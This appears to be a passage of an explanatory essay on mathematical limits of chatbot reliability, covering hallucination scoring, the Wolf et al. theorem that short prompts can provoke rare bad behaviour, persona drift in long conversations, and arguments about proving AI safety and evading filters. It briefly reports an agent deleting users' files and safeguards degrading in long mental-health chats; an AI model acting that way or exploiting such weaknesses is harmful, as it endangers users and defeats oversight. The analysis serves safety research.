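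Xu and colleagues themselves accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a system that can consult outside knowledge. The main reply to all these proofs is that a chatbot may say "I don't know". A chatbot that does so is useful only if it declines at the right times, and Kalai and colleagues propose a marking scheme that rewards this. The instructions give a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

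p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. With the 9-point penalty, a model with an 80 percent chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline. A model with a 95 percent chance would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

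The marking scheme gives a model a reason to decline, but the model still needs a good estimate of p. Developers can estimate p from the model's internal activity, or by asking a question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The three different dates for Kalai's birthday were a clear sign that the answers were unreliable. However, consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time.

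Conformal abstention can guarantee a limit on the rate of wrong answers even when the chatbot's confidence scores are unreliable. Suppose an operator wants the chatbot to answer at most 5 percent of questions wrongly. The operator has it answer 999 questions with known answers (a calibration set) and give a confidence score for each. The operator then picks the lowest cut-off score that leaves no more than 49 wrong answers when the chatbot declines every question scoring below it.

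The next user's question is number 1,000. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to get a wrong answer. Even if the chatbot gets it wrong, at most 50 of the 1,000 questions have wrong answers, so the chance that it is one of them is at most 5 percent. The full proof makes this reasoning precise, and the result holds however the model produces its answers and scores.

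The guarantee applies to the average across all questions, so accuracy on a particular subject may be lower than 95 percent. The 95 percent also includes questions the chatbot declines. If the chatbot answered 600 of the 999 questions and got 49 wrong, about 8 percent of its answers would be wrong. If the confidence scores are poor, the operator may have to set the cut-off so high that the chatbot declines almost everything.

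The guarantee fails when new questions differ from the calibration set. Suppose the chatbot gave wrong answers to 3 percent of calibration questions on familiar topics and 23 percent of those on obscure topics. If 90 percent of the calibration questions were on familiar topics and 10 percent on obscure ones, the overall error rate was 5 percent. If half of the users' questions are on obscure topics, the rate rises to 13 percent, although neither the chatbot nor the cut-off has changed. The operator can collect new calibration questions, but first has to notice the change and then find the correct answers to those questions. A user who looks for questions the chatbot gets wrong also violates the assumption behind the guarantee.

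Another approach is to check each answer against documents. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) argues that no signal inside a model can guarantee in the worst case that an answer is true, but that a system can check whether the evidence it has been given supports the answer. If the evidence is wrong, a supported answer can still be false. Karpowicz also proves an impossibility theorem about the excess confidence that arises when parts of a model compete over the same fact, but he says it is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail".

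### Error rates in 2026

The research company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. This is in effect Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme with t = 0.5.

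Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported early results in which only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a best score of 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In September 2026, it listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, one can work out roughly how often each model was wrong:

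| Model | Right | Index | Wrong (calculated) | Remainder, mostly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |

Fable 5.1 scored higher than Gemini because it answered more questions correctly and gave about as many wrong answers. With a 9-point penalty for each error, Fable's 67 correct and 24 wrong answers per 100 questions would earn 67 − 9 × 24 = −149 points, while declining every question would earn zero. Fable might have declined more often if its instructions had stated the heavier penalty, so this calculation doesn't show the best score it could get.

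Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the lowest rate as 28 percent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In September 2026 the lowest was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This measure is easy to misread because a model that knows very little can still get a low rate by declining nearly every question whose answer it doesn't know.

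These figures measure what models recall from memory on hard questions, so they are a poor guide to everyday questions or to chatbots that search the web. *Introducing SimpleQA* notes that OpenAI's original SimpleQA tests also ran without browsing. Search can supply facts that were missing from the training text, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. But it doesn't help a model count letters, and when it finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. Audits of chatbots' answers about the news are a better guide to how they perform with search.

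### Which errors are a proved limit

The proved limits are narrower than the claim that chatbots will always hallucinate. No system can know an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training text and its other sources. A model that reproduces the statistics of human writing must sometimes state falsehoods about such facts. No program can answer every possible question correctly. DeepSeek-V3 may have had no way of knowing when Adam Kalai was born, but it could have declined to give a date without contradicting any of these theorems.

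Confident guessing is largely a trade-off. Developers can reduce it by changing what they reward, but the chatbot will then sometimes decline a question that it would have got right. An operator can require high confidence for medical questions and less for a pub quiz. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions and still got 26 percent of all the questions wrong.

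Those remaining errors are harder to classify, because nobody can yet ensure that a model recognises what it doesn't know. When the training text contains the fact, or the question contains the answer, none of these proofs rules out a model that either answers correctly or declines to answer. Errors in those cases, including miscounted letters and many invented book titles, result from the limits of present methods.

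## Whether a rare behaviour can always be drawn out by a prompt

Retraining can make a bad habit rare, but the model still gives every possible answer some probability above zero. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that for any model that meets certain assumptions, some message can make the rare answer likely. The theorem is narrower than the common summary, "any behaviour with nonzero probability can be triggered", and the paper's almost equally broad abstract, because a behaviour can have a nonzero probability and still be impossible to provoke.

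### A prompt as evidence

Wolf and colleagues give each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. They call this framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It treats the model as a mixture of two parts:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. The mixture applies to whole texts, as if the model chose one part at the start of each text and kept to it. Anything already in the text is therefore evidence about which part is writing. By Bayes' rule,

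new odds of the bad part = α/(1 − α) × P₋(text)/P₊(text)

In an invented chatbot with α = 0.001, the rude part writes an insult in 90 percent of sentences and the polite part in 0.01 percent, so the rude part is 9,000 times as likely to write one in a given sentence. At the start of a text, the odds that the rude part is writing are 1 to 999, and the chatbot produces an insult about once in 1,000 sentences. If the text already contains one insult, the odds become 9,000 to 999, or about 9 to 1, and the chance that the next sentence is an insult rises to 81 percent. After two insults, the chance is about 90 percent, the same as for the rude part alone.

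Real models seem to respond to text in a roughly similar way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model's apparent belief in a concept follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, which is what repeatedly multiplying the odds would produce. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), researchers gave chat models a growing number of statements in the voice of one of three personas. The models' internal state moved towards that persona's pattern, reaching an average of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a full match. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) speculates that a chatbot begins with most of the probability on the Assistant character and revises this as it reads.

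### The theorem and its numbers

The theorem also needs a measure of how distinguishable the bad part's sentences are from the good part's. For each sentence in a text written by the bad part, we divide its probability under the bad part by its probability under the good part and take the natural logarithm. The average of these logarithms must exceed some positive number β, however long the text becomes. In the invented chatbot, β is about 8.

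The bad part's average score must also be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. For the rude part, γ is −0.8, since 90 percent of its sentences score −1 and 10 percent score +1. Theorem 1 then states that, for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and that this prompt need be no longer than

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

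The proof is short. If the logarithm averages more than β per sentence, at least one text of n sentences must multiply the odds of the bad part by more than e^(βn). Once this factor is large enough to outweigh a small α, the whole model's average score is within ε of the bad part's. For the invented chatbot and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (6.9 + 2.3 + 1.4)/8, or about 1.3, so two sentences are enough.

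For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. This puts α between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed prompt is about one to seven sentences long. The shortest length is (18 + 3.7)/20, or 1.1 sentences, and the longest is (30 + 3.7)/5, or 6.7. Making the bad part a million times rarer would add only 13.8/β sentences, which is fewer than three even when β is 5.

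These estimates cover only two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and come from Llama 2 models, which are several generations old. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into its good and bad parts, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of the bad part. In the first measurement of β, they used the ordinary chat model in place of the good part.

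Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in a Llama 2 model without post-training. They conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to provoke. In an invented example, post-training cuts α from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million and raises β from 2 to 10. The prompt length guaranteed to draw out the behaviour then falls from 5.3 sentences to 2.2.

### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

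Anyone can split a model into two parts on paper, but the theorem needs a split in which one part is consistently bad. Compare the chatbot above with a second invented program, which draws each sentence afresh and makes it an insult with probability 0.001, whatever came before:

| Insults already in the text | Chance of an insult next, two-part chatbot | Chance of an insult next, fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
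| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 81% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.1% |

Both programs produce insults at the same rate at the start, but no prompt can make the second one ruder, because it has no bad part of the kind the theorem requires. If insults score −1 and everything else +1, more than half of a bad part's sentences would have to be insults. If such a part had weight α, a fixed share of the program's texts would be at least half insults, however long they were. The second program draws each sentence afresh, so only about 1 in 10^121 of its 100-sentence texts are at least half insults, and the share shrinks further as texts get longer. α therefore cannot be above zero, even though every insult remains possible.

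Real chatbots lie somewhere between these two programs. The preceding text clearly affects what they write next, and the research on personas suggests that they contain something like distinct characters. But one bad sentence does not always lead to another. When Claude spelled out "BOMB" and began to give instructions, it refused as soon as it had finished the sentence.

The requirement that the bad part stay bad after every prompt is also hard to meet. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to their selected questions only 20 percent of the time. Scoring those answers −1 and the others +1 gives an average of +0.6, so even this model would not qualify as a bad part for those questions. Wolf and colleagues could relax this premise, however, because their proof only requires the bad part to behave badly after the particular prompt that shifts the weights.

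The remaining premise is that the two parts stay distinguishable as the text gets longer. This can fail, because even a polite model will predict a rude next line after ten pages of a rude film script. Suppose the first sentence adds 5 to the log odds of the bad part, the next adds 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on. The total never reaches 10, so if log 1/α is 18, the bad part's weight stays below about 0.03 percent. The theorem still holds if the evidence declines more slowly, with the nth sentence adding an amount proportional to 1/nᵖ for some p between 0 and 1, because the total then grows without limit.

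The Llama experiments give mixed evidence on these premises. In one experiment, the chat model could stand in for the good part because it kept behaving well after reading text from the model standing in for the bad part, and the two models' predictions stayed far apart. In another, the researchers treated the same chat model as the whole mixture, and about three sentences from a slightly differently trained stand-in did shift it. If the first bad stand-in had been a real part of the chat model with a weight in the estimated range, a couple of sentences of its text should have shifted the model too. The experiments show that the mixture picture can describe a real model's behaviour, but not that every bad behaviour corresponds to a part of this kind.

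Even when all its premises hold, the theorem concerns only the average score of the next sentence. It implies that some prompt makes the invented chatbot insulting, but not that any prompt makes it produce a particular insult or a long, accurate set of dangerous instructions.

### Whether some input produces every output

A more recent theorem does concern particular outputs. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that models built like GPT can produce any output, given the right input, for all but a vanishingly small set of possible values of their internal numbers. The proof uses a common design in which each layer adds a correction of limited size to its input. In one dimension, if a layer never moves a number by more than 5, then an input of −1,000 gives a result below −990 and an input of 1,000 gives one above 990. Because the output changes smoothly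 with the input, it must take every value in between.

However, these inputs are lists of numbers that can take any value. A user can only type tokens, and each token corresponds to one fixed list, so the input that produces a given output may not match any message a user could type. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that a suitable input may exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time.

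Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that when a model always picks the most probable next token, most long sequences of tokens cannot be produced by any prompt. The basic reason is that there are too few prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens but 10^100 answers of twenty, so ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10^50 of those answers. The paper also proves a more general limit that holds for prompts of any length, because a model's arithmetic has finite precision. With random sampling, a prompt might still produce one of the unreachable sequences, but never with a probability above 50 percent.

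The two results are compatible because Jiang and Haghtalab assume perfectly exact numbers. Neither settles whether a prompt can draw out a behaviour. Most long sequences of tokens are gibberish, so a model that can't produce most of them may still be able to produce many insults. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simple case in which no prompt can produce a particular behaviour. No opening run of tosses makes a certain ideal predictor of coin tosses predict as if the coin were one of two with different biases.

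### What might prevent it

Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens, so it can give a rare behaviour a probability of exactly zero in ordinary use. But once a prompt has shifted the weights toward the bad part, the tokens that part tends to produce are no longer unlikely. No reasonable cut-off would remove an insult with a 90 percent chance, so Wolf and colleagues say that their result also covers top-p sampling.

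Another defence has the model write several answers and uses a scoring program to choose the best. This adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt guaranteed to draw out the behaviour, where n is the number of answers. With 100 answers and β = 5, it adds 0.9 of a sentence. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds more, in proportion to its length. A 20-sentence system prompt would add about 36 sentences, given the team's estimates for agreeableness and a 10 percent chance that the guarantee fails. All these lengths are upper limits. In the team's experiment, the default system prompt delayed the bad behaviour by only about one sentence.

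Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might in theory protect a model, since a rarer bad part requires a longer prompt. But with β = 5, α would have to be about 10^−2170 for the guaranteed length to reach 1,000 sentences, and many chatbots accept far more text than that. A short limit would also stop users from asking about long documents. A prompt shorter than the guaranteed length may still work, so even a strict limit would not by itself guarantee protection.

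A separate filter is more promising because the theorem does not cover it. A word filter works however the weights shift, but a behaviour such as flattery needs a filter that judges meaning. That filter is usually another model, which will also make mistakes. The theorem leaves open whether one prompt can both shift the chatbot and get past the filter. Wolf and colleagues recommend controls that act while the model is running, and subtracting a persona vector would be one such control.

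Training could in principle remove the bad part, which would make α zero and put the model outside the theorem. The model could still give some bad sentences a probability above zero, as every model must. The program with fresh draws, for example, has no bad part but can produce any insult. Training would have to stop one bad sentence from making another more likely. But nobody can yet inspect a chatbot and confirm that α is zero for a given behaviour. Whether today's chatbots satisfy the theorem's premises is an open question, although people have repeatedly got released chatbots to break their rules.

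### What it means for an ordinary user

The theorem proves that a prompt exists but doesn't show that anyone is likely to type it. If α is 1 in 66 million and nothing shifts the weights, a service giving a million answers a day would draw on the bad part about once every two months. If α is 1 in 10 trillion, it would do so about once every 27,000 years.

Messages shift the weights, but Bayes' rule limits how often they can shift them far. The bad part's new weight, averaged over all texts in proportion to how often the mixture would produce them, equals its original weight α. So at most a fraction 2α of texts produced by the mixture can raise the bad part's weight to one half or more. If α is 1 in 66 million, that is at most 1 text in 33 million. But users don't produce texts with the same frequencies as the mixture. Someone who is angry or in distress may write such a text much more often,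 without trying to provoke anything.

The theory also implies that ordinary conversations should get safer as they go on, because the chatbot's own polite replies become part of the text and count as evidence for the good part. Wolf and colleagues found that provoking a model over several messages therefore takes more text in total than doing it in a single message.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

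One possible cause is that the original instructions lose influence. A 200-token system prompt makes up a fifth of a 1,000-token conversation but a hundredth of a 20,000-token one. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed that models pay less attention to the system prompt as other text accumulates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that the same team saw significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

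In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues tested three open models and found that they drifted most often in long conversations about philosophy and therapy, and were generally stable in those about coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations in much longer coding sessions and found substantial drift in some models. This mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, while their answers to factual questions hardly changed. Condensing the conversation history, as coding tools do to save space, did not reliably reset the drift.

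Long conversations can also lower the quality of a chatbot's work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated users who revealed what they wanted a little at a time. Across six kinds of task, 15 models did 39 percent worse on average than when they received the full instructions at once. Most of the loss was in reliability, because models that made a mistake early on tended not to recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misunderstand what the user intends, and report that a method for correcting this recovered much of the loss. If they are right, the decline has little to do with a hidden bad character. A user can often avoid it by starting a new conversation and giving all the requirements in the first message.

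Developers have made bad answers in long conversations less frequent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI claimed an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes meant to detect risk that builds up over a conversation. In an earlier update, OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standards on mental health had become 65 to 80 percent less common, and cautioned that error rates on its deliberately hard tests do not represent everyday use. An 80 percent reduction spares four in five users who would have received such an answer, but in the theorem, dividing α by five lengthens the guaranteed prompt by only 1.6/β sentences, or a third of a sentence when β is 5.

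## Whether safe behaviour can be proved in advance

Nobody can yet inspect a chatbot and confirm that no prompt will make it behave badly. For some other software, engineers can rule out bad behaviour through formal verification, in which they write down in a logical language what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so on every input. *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on automating such proofs, notes that testing can only reveal bugs, whereas a proof can establish that a system meets its specification. But large projects often take expert teams years, and the proof is frequently longer than the program.

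A proof that a chatbot never behaves harmfully would have to cover every possible message. Some researchers argue, based on the theory of computation, that such a proof is impossible. Others accept that one could exist but argue that it would take too long to find, or that "harmful" is too vague to prove anything about.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The argument from the theory of computation begins with the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Given any procedure claimed to do this, we can write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. If the procedure predicts that the program will stop, the program loops forever, and if it predicts an endless loop, the program stops, so the procedure is wrong about at least one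 program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel, and an author who looks up his own book and does the reverse.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. One example is never printing an insult. Take any program M and write a new program that runs M silently and prints an insult if M ever stops. The new program never prints an insult exactly when M runs forever, so a perfect insult checker would solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction to argue that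 no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people.

Both theorems are correct, but some writers conclude more from them than they prove. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* claims to prove, from Turing's theorem and a related one by Kurt Gödel, that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably.

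### Why people can build reliable calculators

It may still be possible to check a particular program even though no procedure can check every program. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, an essay that supports the argument from computation, also gives the best reply to it, which is that people build reliable calculators even though no general procedure can tell whether a program behaves like one.

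A calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers can receive 10^16 different pairs, too many to try. But if it works column by column, as a schoolchild does, each column receives one of ten digits from each number and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. An engineer can check all 200, then prove that if every column adds correctly, the total will be right. Rice's theorem does not prevent this because the engineer only has to judge one program, whose design makes it easy to check.

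The essay replies that the burden of proof now falls on developers. They would at least have to show that their system never runs arbitrary programs, because otherwise its behaviour "will escape our predictive grasp". This requirement is too strict, though it is fair to ask anyone who promises a guarantee to prove it. If a computer that can run any program passes all its output through a filter that deletes Thai characters, we can know that no Thai will appear without predicting what the program will do.

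A chatbot is harder to check than a calculator because nobody designed its inner workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel calculations that it developed in training. It has no circuit for adding one column of digits that an engineer could check with 200 tests. This difficulty reflects the limits of present methods. Rice's theorem doesn't explain it, because the theorem would hold even if every chatbot were as orderly as a calculator.

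### What the newer impossibility proofs assume

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who reads the code of each one and decides whether it may run. The paper assumes that the programs can perform any computation and run for any length of time, that the rules concern only what a program visibly does, and that the gatekeeper must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Under these assumptions, no finite rulebook can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

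For a prohibition such as "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it opens the safe, but good behaviour so far does not prove that the safe will stay shut. For a duty such as "every customer must eventually get an answer", the gatekeeper can't always confirm either compliance or violation, since a customer who is still waiting might get an answer tomorrow.

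Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook will fail to approve. The program searches for a proof of its own safety under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. Finding a proof would make the program unsafe, so a rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one. The search never succeeds, and the safe stays shut. This is a real gap in the rulebook, but probably only someone trying to defeat that rulebook would write such a program. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6 percent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one that the study could classify. Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical" and does not claim that deployed systems fail.

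In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of an AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". He defines an AGI as a system that can perform any computation and can rewrite itself without limit. He accepts that an exhaustive search could settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, though it might take impossibly long. But he argues that no algorithm can settle in general whether a safety property holds on every possible finite machine, or whether it will still hold after the system next rewrites itself.

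A released chatbot normally has fixed internal numbers until its developer updates it, so the theorem about rewriting does not apply to it directly. Gumbau Mezquita is right that a proof about one version does not automatically carry over to the next. His further conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, is too broad, because his theorem assumes a method of rewriting that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and not every method does. For example, a program could rewrite its stock of jokes every night, pass them all through the same fixed word filter, and never print a blocked word.

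*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) similarly concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any filter on what users type. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any fixed, consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic leaves some true ones unproved. However, the unprovable statement in his proof is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a certain length. Blocking the prompt doesn't require knowing that length. The conclusion also can't hold for every filter, because one that blocked every message would stop all harmful prompts. Perhaps no useful filter can catch every harmful prompt, but this proof does not establish that.

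### Output caps, tools and memory

Melo and colleagues propose that developers avoid the halting problem by building systems that always stop. Most chatbots already do this for a single answer, because each pass through the model takes a fixed number of calculations and the serving software limits the number of tokens. In principle, someone could therefore run the chatbot on every input it accepts, with every random seed, and check the results. Melo and colleagues point out that guaranteed stopping only makes it possible to determine whether a chatbot is safe, since it could still produce something harmful before it stops.

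The original problem returns when a chatbot can use tools. Suppose a chatbot can run code, and a user asks for a program that checks every even number from 4 upwards and deletes a folder if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. Pérez-Acle uses almost the same program as an example of short, readable code that nobody can certify as safe.

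A time limit makes this program easy to judge. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, and an ordinary computer could not get that far in an hour, so the folder would still be there after an hour's run. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program must sometimes run for about as long as the time limit itself, because a program can again consult the checker and do the opposite. In the worst case, the checker might as well run the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that blocks the forbidden action if the program attempts it.

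A faster checker has to make mistakes or leave some programs undecided, and leaving them undecided can work well. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run in the core of an operating system, allows only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

Melo and colleagues observe that a model that always stops can be part of a loop that does not. An AI agent (a chatbot that carries out a task over many steps) finishes each reply and then starts another. The researchers suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. The counter has to cover everything the agent does. Memory makes this difficult, because an agent that saves notes at the end of one session and reads them at the start of the next can continue indefinitely even if each session is limited.

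Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. A proof about an agent that sends e-mail has to cover what happens after the e-mail arrives, whereas a proof about a chatbot that only writes text can end with the text. The agent's inputs may include web pages written by strangers as well as the user's messages.

### Too many prompts to try

Even a chatbot without tools accepts too many inputs for anyone to check them all. There are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens and 10^5000 of 1,000 tokens. A computer testing a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^35.

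*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why well-chosen test questions don't guarantee safe behaviour. A verifier that can check only a model's answers may have to try every prompt, because any prompt it skips could be the one that goes wrong. A practical verifier has to use the model's internal structure, and the set of prompts it covers needs a compact description, such as every message of the form "What is X plus Y?"

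Using the internal structure is also hard in the worst case. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but a quick way of always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which no quick method is known. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the 2017 proof among several similar results.

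The reason is that a ReLU network can contain a logic puzzle. Imagine 300 on-off switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch A is on, or switch B is on, or switch C is off". Let a, b and c be 1 for on and 0 for off. Then

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up these results for all the conditions, and a few extra ReLU operations penalise any switch left between on and off. Asking whether the network's output can ever reach the total number of conditions is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. There are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, ways to set the switches, and nobody knows a method that avoids an enormous search in every case.

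This result applies to the hardest networks, which were built to contain hard puzzles. A network trained to read handwriting may be much easier to check, and Großmann makes the same reservation about all the results he lists. One of them concerns a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Bergsträßer and colleagues found that checking simple properties of this simplified form can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

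Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, takes a much stronger position, calling a "safety-critical AI system" a logical impossibility. One of his arguments is that checking an AI system's safety is coNP-complete. This is the reverse of the NP-complete problem of finding one bad input, because the checker has to show that there are none. He assumes a type of system flexible enough to fit any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a given set of inputs, and requires safety on every input. Under these assumptions, some possible systems must be hard to check, but a developer may still be able to choose one that is easy to check. Yao himself lists limiting a system's capability as a way to avoid the problem.

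Current tools are still a long way from being able to verify a chatbot. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks set for seven verification tools. Each task specifies a network, a range of inputs, and a property that the output must have throughout that range. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but the two image-recognising transformers in another set of tasks had only 68,000 to 76,000. The designers of that set kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. Both transformers misclassified about four in ten ordinary pictures.

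For these transformers, the tools had to prove that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range would not alter the classification. The sentence-classifying networks had about 4,000 parameters each. These networks were the competition's challenges, so their sizes do not show what the tools managed to verify. By comparison, the Qwen model that wrote 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman has 235 billion parameters, about three million times as many as the larger transformer.

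Tools that check a network's actual program code, including how it rounds numbers, can handle only even smaller networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts their limit at 64 to 512 neurons, the simple units that make up a network.

### Nothing to prove it against

Proving that a chatbot is safe requires a precise definition of safe behaviour, which more computing power would not provide. A calculator can be checked against the definition of addition, but "helpful" and "harmless" have no such definition. For example, telling users which household cleaners are dangerous to mix protects most of the people who ask, but may also help someone who wants to cause harm. A rule against naming dangerous mixtures would be easy to state but would make the chatbot less safe for most people.

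Großmann distinguishes three difficulties. People disagree about which values an AI system should follow, it is hard to find out what they want or what an action will lead to, and their values change, sometimes because of the AI systems they use. In his example, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless until a new germ appears that relies on a closely related process. The same knowledge could then help someone make the germ more dangerous. A specification written before the germ appeared could not have covered it.

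Narrower rules can also be ambiguous. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), which has language models design circuits from formal requirements, notes that a description in ordinary language can have several valid formal versions. A shop that accepts returns "within 30 days" might count from the purchase or from the delivery, and the deadline might apply to posting the goods or to their arrival at the shop. That makes four possible rules, and a program could provably follow one of them while the shop meant another.

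But some guarantees do not require a definition of "harmless". A bank can require that its chatbot never display a full card number, even if the bank has not decided which values the chatbot should have. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. The specification problem prevents a proof of good behaviour in general, but proofs about particular behaviours may still be possible if someone can define those behaviours.

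### Restricting what a chatbot can do

An operator can guarantee some of these behaviours with the method that blocks Thai characters, which can also force every answer into a fixed format. Suppose a shop's assistant fills in refund forms with an eight-digit order number and an amount from £0 to £500. Before drawing each token, the serving software works out which tokens could come next in a valid form and sets the probability of all others to zero. After the eighth digit of the order number, it allows no more digits. Every completed form will then be valid, with no refund above £500, but the model could still enter £400 when the customer paid £40.

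A restriction on actions works in the same way. If the operating system does not allow an agent to delete files, the agent can't delete them, whatever command the model writes. The users whose files GPT-5.6 deleted had mostly switched off such protections. These guarantees still depend on ordinary software, which can have bugs like the one that made Codex switch languages.

The shop could go further and limit its assistant to ten statements that its lawyers have approved. The model reads the customer's message and picks a number from 1 to 10, and ordinary software prints the matching statement. The shop can therefore guarantee that every reply, whatever the message, will be one of the ten statements, word for word. No prompt can make the assistant invent a refund policy. Even if the model has an ill-behaved part of the kind that Wolf and colleagues describe, that part can only make it pick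 an unsuitable statement from the ten.

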